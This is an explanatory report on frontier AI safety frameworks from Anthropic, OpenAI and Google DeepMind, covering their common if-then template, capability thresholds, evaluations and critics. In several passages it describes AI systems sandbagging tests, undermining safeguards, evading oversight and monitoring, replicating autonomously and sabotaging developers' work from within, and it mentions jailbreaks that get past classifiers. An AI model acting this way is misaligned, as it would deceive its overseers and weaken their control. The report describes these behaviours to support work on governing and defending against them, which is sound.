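# Frontier AI safety frameworks: their common template, its assumptions and its critics

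## Where the common template came from and why it matters

A frontier safety framework is a policy that an AI developer publishes to explain how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. "Frontier" refers to general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced in existence. Such a model might help someone make a biological weapon, carry out damaging cyberattacks, or act on its own in ways that its developer cannot stop. Companies mostly deal with everyday faults, such as biased or false answers, in other policies. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its a Frontier Safety Framework. By December 2025, twelve companies had published such a framework.

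Most of the twelve follow a common template. The developer names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and requires set safeguards once a model has it. A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures against misuse or theft of the model, or harmful conduct by the model itself. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, points out that these developers use capability as a proxy for risk, presuming that a model above a certain level poses an unacceptable risk unless protective measures are in place. This proxy is practical because developers can test what a model is able to do, but nobody can easily measure how likely a catastrophe is.

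### A simple if-then rule

The template goes back to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Until late 2023 METR was ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) includes a worked example about biological weapons, a threat that most later frameworks also cover.

Suppose a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory protocols for a bioweapon, making scarce expertise widely available. The developer would have to ensure that no user, inside or outside the company, could get such help from the model, whether by restricting use, monitoring it, or training the model to refuse with very high reliability. It would also need information security strong enough to keep malicious actors from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because a thief could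 run the model without the restrictions.

A developer that could not prevent misuse of a model would have to refrain from deploying it, even to its own staff. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as possible and develop no further models with such abilities until its security was good enough. Poor security stops development as well as release because a model can be stolen even if it is never released.

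Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called this an "if-then" structure at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 (Amodei, 2023, *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*). His reason was that AI models improve predictably overall, but no one can predict when a model will acquire a particular skill. He compared this to a car industry in which any new model might turn out to have a rocket boost. A developer therefore cannot schedule its precautions by date, but it can decide beforehand what to do if a given ability appears, and test often enough to notice.

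### The line of descent, 2023 to 2025

METR, then called ARC Evals, had the idea for these frameworks first, although its proposal came out on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic's policy took effect. Anthropic (2023) described its commitments as "in the spirit of" a framework that ARC Evals and Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, were then developing. It thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration" and consulted both ARC Evals and Christiano on its tests for autonomous replication, the ability of a model to acquire resources and sustain copies of itself. METR credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content and design. Anthropic added a ladder of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

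Governments took up the idea almost at once. In October 2023, ahead of its summit, the UK government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies and issued a guide to what such policies might contain, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The guide gave the pattern a new name, "responsible capability scaling". Companies would assess risks before developing or deploying a model, set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific mitigations at each threshold, and prepare to pause if those mitigations were not ready. The government presented these practices as options and said it did not intend to mandate them.

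OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a beta, on 18 December 2023. In it, OpenAI (2023) recognised other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies and encouraged the rest of the industry to adopt similar approaches. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) said the framework followed "the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling", the UK government's name for the pattern, and built on the company's own research into testing for critical capabilities.

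Google DeepMind's framework (2024) puts more emphasis on capabilities than the British government's guide did, and gives outsiders a smaller role. The guide described *risk* thresholds, which a company would define in terms of risk to everyone affected and might support with estimates of probability. The first core component of responsible capability scaling in Google DeepMind's framework is to identify *capability* levels at which models pose heightened risk. The guide also links its thresholds to dangerous capabilities, but the framework makes capability, a proxy for risk, central to the definition. The government also suggested that companies share risk assessments with authorities and other AI companies, and use external verification such as independent audits. Google DeepMind wrote that it would involve external parties "where appropriate".

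On 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, sixteen companies signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks, as three companies had already done, before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The signatories listed in the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), include several from Asia and the Middle East: Zhipu.ai of China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Naver and Samsung of South Korea. OpenAI was one of the three companies that already had a framework, and in the same release its head of global affairs welcomed the commitments as a way to spread safety practices "like the Preparedness Framework",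 OpenAI's own.

The other companies took time to follow. When the first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* came out in August 2024, there were only three detailed policies to compare. Four more companies signed the Seoul text in February 2025. According to MLex (2025), they were the chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index from that year, lists eleven published frameworks and seven signatories with none. IBM and Samsung fall in between, IBM with a summary of its existing governance practices and Samsung with a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Nvidia then published its framework, and the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta,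 G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories are therefore missing from METR's list, including all three Chinese ones. Pistillo notes that seventeen Chinese developers made their own voluntary commitments in 2024, including promises to define safety risk baselines and to manage risk throughout development and deployment. But the template in published frameworks is mainly the work of American companies, with a few companies from Canada, South Korea and the Gulf.

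The strongest evidence that later documents drew on earlier ones concerns Anthropic's debt to METR, which both organisations acknowledged within weeks. OpenAI's acknowledgement is weaker evidence, because a company can recognise others' work without having copied it. For the remaining companies, the evidence is the judgement of Williams and Freund, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, who write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. They do not trace the borrowing company by company. METR also claims to have introduced the concept, but it is an interested party, since it proposed the pattern, advised the first company to adopt it, and now keeps the public index of the results. On the index page, *Published company policies*, METR also offers draft frameworks for other developers to look at, which it says are illustrative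 and not recommendations.

### What METR and the Seoul signatories put on paper

METR proposed five components for a good policy: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. The Seoul text has eight commitments under three broad outcomes. The two cover many of the same topics, but the Seoul text is far less specific.

| Part of the template | METR, September 2023 | UK and Republic of Korea governments, May 2024 |
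|---|---|---|
| Danger level fixed in advance | Specific observations about dangerous capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe | Thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate mitigation |
| Examples of dangers | Bioweapons and autonomous replication, each worked through | None; companies supply their own |
| Testing | Procedures that promptly catch early warning signs | Risk assessment before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
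| Safeguards | Those necessary to contain the named danger | Companies explain how they will choose and apply them |
| Halting | Readiness to pause further capability improvements, with an exception for reckless rivals | No development or deployment if mitigations cannot keep risk below the threshold |
| Outside checks | Ways for key stakeholders to verify compliance, and room for third-party critique | Public transparency with exceptions, and an account of how outsiders take part, "if at all" |

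The most important difference is in the first row. The Seoul text lets a company define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other relevant factors. A company could comply by stating a maximum acceptable likelihood of a mass-casualty event, without describing any dangerous capability. Yet METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. The Seoul text also doesn't list specific dangers, but the first policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cover biology, cyberattack and autonomy, and the first two remain standard in later policies. This suggests, but does not prove, that the newcomers modelled their frameworks on the existing ones and that Seoul mainly gave them a deadline. Companies that consult the same experts about the same technology could also arrive at similar lists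 independently.

The Seoul commitment is, on its face, stricter than METR about halting. METR allowed for an exception because it worried that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones pressed on. In some scenarios, a developer might continue if it judged its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities plainly that its own scaling was no longer safe. The Seoul text has no such exception, but it allows companies to change their approach over time if they publicly explain why.

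METR expected voluntary commitments of this kind to be insufficient, and in October 2023 it revised its post after readers worried that it might appear to offer them as a replacement for regulation. It also warned that the science of testing for catastrophic risks was very new, so tests might miss real warning signs or constantly raise false alarms. It argued that people who fear AI and people who think the fear is premature could both accept a promise to stop if specific abilities appeared, as long as the tests were accurate. METR added that the companies' experience would serve as practice for later public rules, and lawmakers in California and the European Union have since drawn on that experience.

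### Why it matters that the frameworks are alike

METR expected outsiders to compare the policies, criticise them and so improve them. Amodei hoped for a "race to the top" in which companies and countries built on one another's ideas. In a statement that the UK government published with the Seoul announcement, the Chinese researcher Yi Zeng asked developers to share their experience of risk assessment so that companies would not repeat one another's mistakes. These exchanges work well for mistakes that somebody has noticed, but a shared method can also spread an unnoticed mistake to every company that adopts it.

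A simple calculation illustrates the trade-off, using hypothetical numbers because nobody has measured the real ones. In this example, five developers each have a 20% chance of overlooking a real hazard.

Suppose five developers each have a 20% chance of overlooking a hazard. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five overlook it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If they all rely on the same assumptions, so that they are right or wrong together, both chances are 20%.

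| How the errors relate | All five miss the hazard | At least one misses it | Average number who miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.03% | 67% | 1 |
| Shared half the time | 10% | 44% | 1 |
| Fully shared | 20% | 20% | 1 |

The last column is the same in every row. Sharing a view does not by itself make developers more or less careful on average, but it makes them more likely to err at the same time. It is then much less likely that only one developer is careless, or that one dissents and raises the alarm when the others are wrong.

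Which of the two effects matters more depends on the hazard. If a single lapse is enough for disaster, for instance because one company releases the weights of a dangerous model and nobody can recall them, the middle column is the relevant one, and a shared view is an advantage. If a warning from one company can protect the rest, the first column matters more, and there the fully shared error is about 600 times as likely as the independent one. Such a warning helps others only if the developer shares it and its rivals act on it.

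If the five developers err independently, their reports also give outsiders information. In about two cases out of three, some would report the hazard and others would not, which would give a regulator who saw the reports a reason to investigate. If the developers fully shared one view, their reports would always agree, and five reassuring reports would be no stronger evidence than one.

Two caveats apply to the contrast between the extremes. First, a common method may be better than what each developer would have devised alone. If it cut the chance of overlooking the hazard from 20% to 5%, both figures for fully shared error would fall to 5%. That would protect much better against a single careless developer, but it would still be more than 150 times as likely as in the independent case that every developer misses the hazard. Second, real developers were never independent. They hire from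 the same pool of researchers and read the same papers, and several had consulted METR before any template existed. They probably started near the middle of the table, so the template can account only for the change from there.

The danger also depends on what the companies share. It is small for a common format for reporting test results, but greater for a common list of hazards, because a hazard missing from the list may go untested at every company at once. In 2023 OpenAI called its own list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", categories of catastrophic risk that nobody was yet tracking. Such a search is most useful to the other four developers if it does not start from the assumptions that all five already hold.

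## How the three main frameworks work and what they assume

By late 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each rewritten their first framework at least once. The versions then in force were Anthropic's version 2.2 (in effect from 14 May 2025), OpenAI's version 2 (15 April 2025) and Google DeepMind's version 3.0 (22 September 2025). They are detailed enough for a reader to follow a model from the first test to the decision to release it, and to see what each company assumed. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised theirs, and OpenAI is revising its own.

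### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) pairs each Capability Threshold with a set of Required Safeguards. Anthropic groups these safeguards into AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards, each of which covers deployment, to prevent misuse, and security, to prevent theft of the model's weights. Until May 2025, every Anthropic model ran under ASL-2, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests and enough security to stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 safeguards have to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, as well as attempted theft by groups such as organised criminals, terrorists and corporate spies.

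Version 2.2 has four thresholds. Two concern help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, one for people with basic technical training and one for state weapons programmes. The other two concern AI research. A model reaches AI R&D-4 if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. It reaches AI R&D-5 if it speeds up the field so much that two years' progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, takes one year.

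Anthropic calculates that rate in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. It multiplies three yearly gains: 4.2 times from computing power, 2.8 times from algorithms and 3 times from improvements made after training. The product is about 35, so two years' progress in one year would be a gain of 35², which Anthropic rounds to a thousandfold. The post-training figure is an informal estimate, and squaring magnifies any error in it. If Anthropic had used 2 instead of 3, the threshold would be about 550.

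Anthropic's own staff test its models in two stages. They first check whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one that went through a full assessment. A model meets this standard if its effective compute has grown fourfold, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) and similar techniques have accumulated. The team then carries out a comprehensive assessment, in which it maps the most likely routes to serious harm and tests a version of the model without the safety training that might hide its abilities. It tries to draw out as much of the model's capability as a realistic attacker could, and informally forecasts how much the results will improve before the next round.

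If the team cannot show that the model is unlikely to reach a threshold, the company must act as though the model had crossed it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the model needs more protection based on a written Capability Report. Before deployment, they must share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults, but the policy does not require either to approve it.

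Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released under ASL-3 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The tests in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) included trials of how much the model helped people trying to acquire a bioweapon, probing by experts, and long virology tasks. Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4, but the tests left it unable to rule out the degree of help that calls for ASL-3. It said at the launch that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed ASL-3, and that it might remove the protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

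For deployment, ASL-3 meant a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that read Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of CBRN content. Anthropic also offered rewards to people who found jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's restrictions. These deployment measures dealt only with CBRN weapons, and only with universal jailbreaks, which reliably unlock long chains of dangerous instructions. For security, Anthropic had more than 100 controls, including early limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out under these limits and might set off an alarm.

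Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard that same month so that it no longer covered insiders with sophisticated access to the weights. It reasoned that the CBRN danger comes from many people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to give them that access.

If Anthropic could not meet ASL-3 in time, it could use simpler interim measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model, or delete the weights if its security measures fell short. It would also pause training of any model of comparable ability until the security standard was in place. Anthropic expected to need the stronger steps only rarely.

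### OpenAI and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

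An OpenAI model at the High level needs security controls during development and safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be, so its rule was to halt further development of Critical models until it had.

Every model within the framework's scope goes through automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that would indicate the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal leaders appointed by the company's leadership for one-year terms. The group may find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or red-teaming (experts attacking a system to expose its weaknesses).

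For a model over a threshold, staff write a second report, on the safeguards, and the group recommends whether to deploy. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI notes that its two reports parallel the pair in Anthropic's updated policy. In 2023, OpenAI had acknowledged other companies' policies only in general terms.

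ChatGPT agent, launched on 17 July 2025, can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes two problems in measuring its capabilities. Web access can inflate the agent's score by letting it look up answers it could not have worked out. Tests can also underestimate the agent, because a determined user might find better prompts or tools than the testers did, so OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound.

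OpenAI concluded that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It still treated the launch as High as a precaution and activated the matching safeguards. The agent was the first OpenAI product classified as High for biological risk, according to Fortune (2025).

Both companies therefore strengthened their safeguards before they were sure they had to, but their rules did not bind them equally. Anthropic's policy requires stronger safeguards in cases of doubt, because a model that the company cannot show to be below the threshold counts as having crossed it. OpenAI leaves the decision to "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so the same doubt could have led to a different result.

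### Google DeepMind and Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. To set one, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the minimum abilities a model would need for them. One set covers misuse for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour. Another covers models that accelerate or automate machine learning research.

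The last set covers misalignment, which here means that an AI agent has aims its developers did not intend and becomes difficult to control. At the lower of its two levels, a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that it might undermine human control. At the higher level, even monitoring the model's written reasoning would no longer rule this out. Google DeepMind calls this part exploratory and does not make deployment depend on it.

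The company sets an alert threshold below each Critical Capability Level, meant to catch a model before it could reach that level between assessments. If a model sets off an alert, the company studies it more closely and prepares a response plan. If the model reaches a Critical Capability Level for misuse, staff must write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, which others can assess. An "appropriate governance function" must find the case adequate before external release, but the framework does not identify that function further.

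Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a case that falls between the alert level and the threshold. For cyberattacks, the company studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years. It split each into seven phases and asked specialists what each phase had cost and how much of it AI might automate. It then used Gemini 3 Pro's test results to estimate how much cheaper the model could make such an attack. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set, but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish.

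That was enough for the alert, but Google DeepMind judged that it fell short of the Critical Capability Level. Because the model had not reached such a level in any domain, the company deemed it acceptable for deployment and kept its cyber safeguards as a precaution. Outside specialists also tested a similar earlier version, which the company judged was not materially different from the final one.

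Under a rule similar to Anthropic's, Google DeepMind must apply the corresponding safeguards if it cannot rule out that a model has reached a level. The result of an assessment also depends on which version of the framework is used. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the CBRN alert under the previous version. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did not set it off under version 3.0, which the company considered better calibrated to real-world harm. Because both the model and the framework had changed, an outsider cannot tell from the missing alert whether Gemini 3 Pro was any less dangerous.

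All three companies may also require less of themselves if a rival is careless. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's conditions are stricter. It must rigorously confirm the rival's release, announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and still protect its model better than the rival does. As a routine part of a safety case for misuse, Google DeepMind may consider, among other factors, what other public models can do and how well their makers guard them.

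### OpenAI's five criteria for a danger worth tracking

A company must choose its domains before it can set thresholds. Anthropic cites research, forecasters and talks with experts to explain its choice, and Google DeepMind cites early research. OpenAI goes further and gives five criteria, which it says Meta's framework helped inform. A capability becomes a Tracked Category only if the risk it creates meets all five.

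The risk must be *plausible*, which means that OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm, such as a model coaching a terrorist through laboratory work. A risk that nobody can yet describe as a sequence of steps does not qualify, however grave it may be. OpenAI said it was not tracking autonomous replication because the threat models were immature.

It must also be *measurable*, through tests that closely track the potential for harm. Biology qualifies because experts can write questions about every stage of making a weapon. OpenAI's first framework included nuclear weapons, but the second moved them to a lower list, partly because nobody can fully study their development without access to classified information. OpenAI also pointed to physical obstacles, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. Unlike the secrecy, these obstacles are a reason to think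 the risk itself is smaller.

OpenAI defines *severe* harm as thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This excludes most fraud, discrimination and individual tragedies, which OpenAI covers in other policies. Severe harm can come from many smaller events as well as a single large one. For example, the High level for cybersecurity includes models that would let criminals carry out familiar attacks in much greater volume.

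OpenAI uses *net new* to describe an outcome that could not be achieved with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and without frontier AI. The definition takes scale, cost and attacker into account, so a known weapon counts if a model enables people to make it who could not have done so before. Help that a search engine already gave does not count. The early date matters because if the baseline included each new generation of models, the next one would seem to add little. Anthropic guards against the same problem by comparing its models with the online resources of 2023.

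Finally, the harm must be *instantaneous or irremediable*, meaning that people feel it at once or nobody can feasibly put it right. AI self-improvement qualifies because, although it could build up over months, it might be impossible to reverse. Slow harms that society can still correct are excluded.

This last criterion probably explains why OpenAI dropped persuasion, which was in its first framework. OpenAI says only that persuasion risks do not fit the criteria and that many of them need society-wide solutions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay by the blogger thezvi, attributes the exclusion to the fifth criterion, for lack of any other technical explanation. The essay also objects that OpenAI has confined itself to "specific named and measurable things that might go wrong".

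A risk that fails the test may still become a Research Category, which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. Version 2 listed five: nuclear and radiological weapons, autonomous replication, long-range autonomy (carrying out a long plan such as a cyberattack without human direction), sandbagging (performing differently in tests than in real use) and undermining safeguards. Persuasion was not among them either.

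### Six assumptions in the three texts

OpenAI's criteria set out which dangers deserve preparation, and the other two frameworks reflect much of the same thinking without listing it as criteria. The six assumptions below are an interpretation of the three texts, not the companies' own statement. A developer would have to believe them, at least roughly, for these rules to be sufficient, though each assumption has exceptions.

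| Assumption | A provision that relies on it | An exception |
|---|---|---|
| Danger comes from capabilities | Google DeepMind deems a model acceptable if it reaches no Critical Capability Level | OpenAI also studies a model's propensity to undermine safeguards |
| It lies in a few nameable domains | OpenAI believes "a limited number of AI capabilities" could pose new severe risks | OpenAI's Research Categories |
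| It shows in tests in time | Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are there to give early warning | Anthropic and Google DeepMind strengthen safeguards if they cannot rule the danger out |
| It strikes as a sudden, severe event | OpenAI tracks harms that are "instantaneous or irremediable" | Google DeepMind's level for harmful manipulation |
| It arises mainly at release or theft | Google DeepMind requires misuse safeguards "only for external deployment" | OpenAI requires safeguards for Critical models during development |
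| The developer can judge it | Each company makes its own final decision | Outside experts test models and review procedures |

The case for assessing capabilities is that a model cannot cause harm it lacks the ability to cause. Google DeepMind reasons that a model below every threshold "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm. This follows if the company has found all the main routes to harm and correctly estimated the minimum capability each one requires.

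The companies mostly consider what a model tends to do only after assessing what it can do. OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment once a model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category. Anthropic must argue that it has dealt with the risk of misaligned goals once a model reaches AI R&D-4. Even Google DeepMind's misalignment levels measure abilities. In tests for these levels, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro solved three of 11 challenges in understanding its own situation and one of four in stealth. The results show how well the model could evade oversight but not whether it would try.

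The frameworks assume that danger lies in *a few nameable domains* partly for practical reasons, since a company cannot test for everything. The companies know that their lists may be incomplete, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind commit to reviewing their frameworks at least once a year. Anthropic comes closest to checking the assumption directly, by requiring its team to make a compelling case for each threshold that it has not missed a threat model with substantial risk. But a team that checks one threshold at a time could easily overlook a danger that falls under none of them.

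A framework can also list a risk without requiring safeguards against it. For cyberattacks, Anthropic promised continuing assessment and specialised tests, before or after deployment, but set no threshold and required no safeguards. A model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity would have triggered fixed duties under OpenAI's framework but only further assessment under Anthropic's.

For danger to *show in tests in time*, the tests must detect an ability and the developer must run them early enough. OpenAI regards any single test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and if a model is sandbagging, it plans to work around this or assume a cautious upper estimate. On timing, Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between assessments in October 2024 from three months' worth of improvements after training to six, because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test frequently at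 the expense of better testing. It also dropped a fixed safety margin because it judged the science too immature to determine how large the margin should be.

Anthropic and OpenAI applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent without waiting for proof that the models had dangerous capabilities, which is evidence that caution can make up for imprecise tests. But developers need some warning sign to prompt that caution, such as an ambiguous result on a biology test, and they won't get one from testing if nobody thought to test for the ability in question.

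The assumption that harm will be *sudden and severe* has the weakest support across the three texts. Only OpenAI makes speed a criterion, and even there a slow harm qualifies if nobody can undo it. Anthropic doesn't say how fast catastrophic harm must arrive, and it left out persuasion because the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood", not because the harm would be slow. Google DeepMind covers manipulation over many exchanges with a model, but it recommends only modest security for such a model, partly because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. The assumption fits the companies' picture of misuse much better than their thresholds for AI research, which concern AI that speeds up its own development. It fits those thresholds badly in all three frameworks. OpenAI's Critical level, for example, can depend on a faster pace of progress that lasts for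 several months.

The focus on *release or theft* assumes that only the developer's staff can use a well-guarded model. Anthropic therefore allows training to continue once it has met the ASL-3 security standard, even if it has not met the deployment standard. But this assumption has the most exceptions, which concern what a model might do inside the company. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before it deploys a model with High cyber ability internally on a large scale. It reasons that a model able to get past the company's technical barriers and monitoring, and to act on its own for long periods, could weaken the company's control over every other risk.

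Google DeepMind extended its safety cases to large-scale internal use of models that reach its machine learning research levels. Its reasons were that such models might act without direction and that developers would probably build them into their own work (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). Neither company puts a number on "large-scale". Anthropic's deployment standards cover employees as well as customers, but for internal use it accepts access controls and monitoring instead of the intensive red-teaming it requires for general release. For AI R&D-4, its main worry is that AI systems will sabotage the company's work from within, which can happen even if no model is released or stolen.

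The frameworks also assume that *the developer can judge* the danger. Outsiders contribute evidence at all three companies, but the companies decide what to do with it. Google DeepMind let independent groups choose their own methods for testing Gemini 3 Pro, but it selected the groups and made the final determination. OpenAI commits to third-party capability tests if it thinks a deployment warrants them and if they are available and feasible. Anthropic promises a roughly yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, "not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the required people had signed a report without checking whether its conclusions were correct. Anthropic would also notify the US government of any model that needed more than ASL-2 protections, but this would give the government no power over the release. The strongest check on a chief executive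 in any of the three texts is an internal one, the power of OpenAI's board to reverse a decision.

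## The case for a common template

Holden Karnofsky makes the case for the common template in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He had worked with METR on the idea in 2023, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He relies largely on a point METR had already made, that people who disagree about the danger can still accept the same rule. Defenders of the template do not claim that all its assumptions are right, and Karnofsky concedes that the risks now getting attention may not turn out to be the most important ones.

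### Agreeing on the rule but not the odds

People who disagree about when a dangerous capability will arrive, or whether it ever will, can accept the same if-then commitment. Those who expect it soon also expect the commitment to bring strong safeguards soon, while those who expect it much later or never see that until then they must do little more than test. Karnofsky adds rough numbers to the bioweapon example so that both sides know what they are agreeing to. He describes an attacker with a college education but no deep expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months. The trigger is a model whose advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

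A hypothetical example shows why people who disagree about the risk can accept the same rule. Suppose the safeguards would cost a developer $100 million if a model reached the threshold. A sceptic who sees a 2% chance of that expects the rule to cost $2 million, plus testing. A worried colleague who sees a 50% chance expects it to cost $50 million and considers the money well spent.

False alarms raise the sceptic's expected cost sharply. If the tests wrongly flag a harmless model one time in five, that cost rises from $2 million to about $22 million ((0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2) × $100 million), while the worried colleague's rises only from $50 million to $60 million. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's caution in cases of doubt protects the public better, but it also makes false alarms more likely, which makes the rule harder for a sceptic to accept.

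Karnofsky also explains why the tests are often inconclusive. The ideal experiment would have novices try to build a weapon with the model's help, and nobody can run it. Developers mostly use tests that are easier than the real task, such as questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably not dangerous, but passing doesn't establish whether it is.

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that some of its models had clearly approached its thresholds, but that it often could not tell whether they had crossed them. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Because it was uncertain itself, it had only a weak case to make to them, and a wider consensus about risk mostly did not develop. People can agree on an if-then rule beforehand and still disagree about whether its condition has been met.

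*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a harsher objection. It imagines a commitment written in 2020 that would have halted development if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since done such things, or nearly done them, and the essay concludes that companies should pause. Nobody made that commitment, so nobody has broken it. The example is arguably a reason to write thresholds down early, because people get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them, and a written threshold at least records what they used to think.

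People outside the companies also support the if-then form. According to *There Is a Solution to AI’s Existential Risk Problem*, another LessWrong essay, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among those who recommended it in the journal Science in 2024.

### A shared vocabulary and the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies support, does much of the work of turning similar policies into a common vocabulary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its director, Meserole (2026), named the same six members in testimony to a US congressional subcommittee in June 2026. The forum's *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to the end of July 2026, including a brief on a shared threshold for biology.

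The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains why most companies settled on capability thresholds. The computing power used in training is easy to measure, but a threshold based on it would miss a small model with dangerous abilities. A threshold based on risk is the most direct. Aviation regulators, for instance, set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have long records of how aircraft fail, and nothing comparable exists for frontier AI. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two. The brief adds that a company without thresholds set in advance may make its safety decisions ad hoc.

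The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) fits the frameworks of all six members into a two-step scheme. A model crosses an *enabling capability threshold* when it has abilities that could lead to extreme harm if the developer released it without further safeguards. The developer then assesses whether the model, with safeguards in place, meets an *acceptable training or deployment threshold*, considering the model's abilities, how well the safeguards are likely to work and how well society could cope with an attack.

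The scheme has two steps because a dangerous ability does not always lead to harm in the setting the developer has planned. Meta, for example, rates a model's risk according to how it intends to release the model. The same model could be acceptable on Meta's own servers but unacceptable as a free download.

| Company | Enabling capability threshold | Question before release or further training |
|---|---|---|
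| Amazon | Critical Capability Threshold | Do safeguards "appropriately mitigate the risks"? |
| Anthropic | Capability Threshold | Does a Safeguards Assessment find the risks adequately mitigated? |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Level | Does a safety case show that the remaining risk is acceptable? |
| Meta | Capability essential to a threat scenario | Is the risk moderate, high or critical for this kind of release? |
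| Microsoft | Capability Threshold | Do mitigations "effectively reduce potential harms"? |
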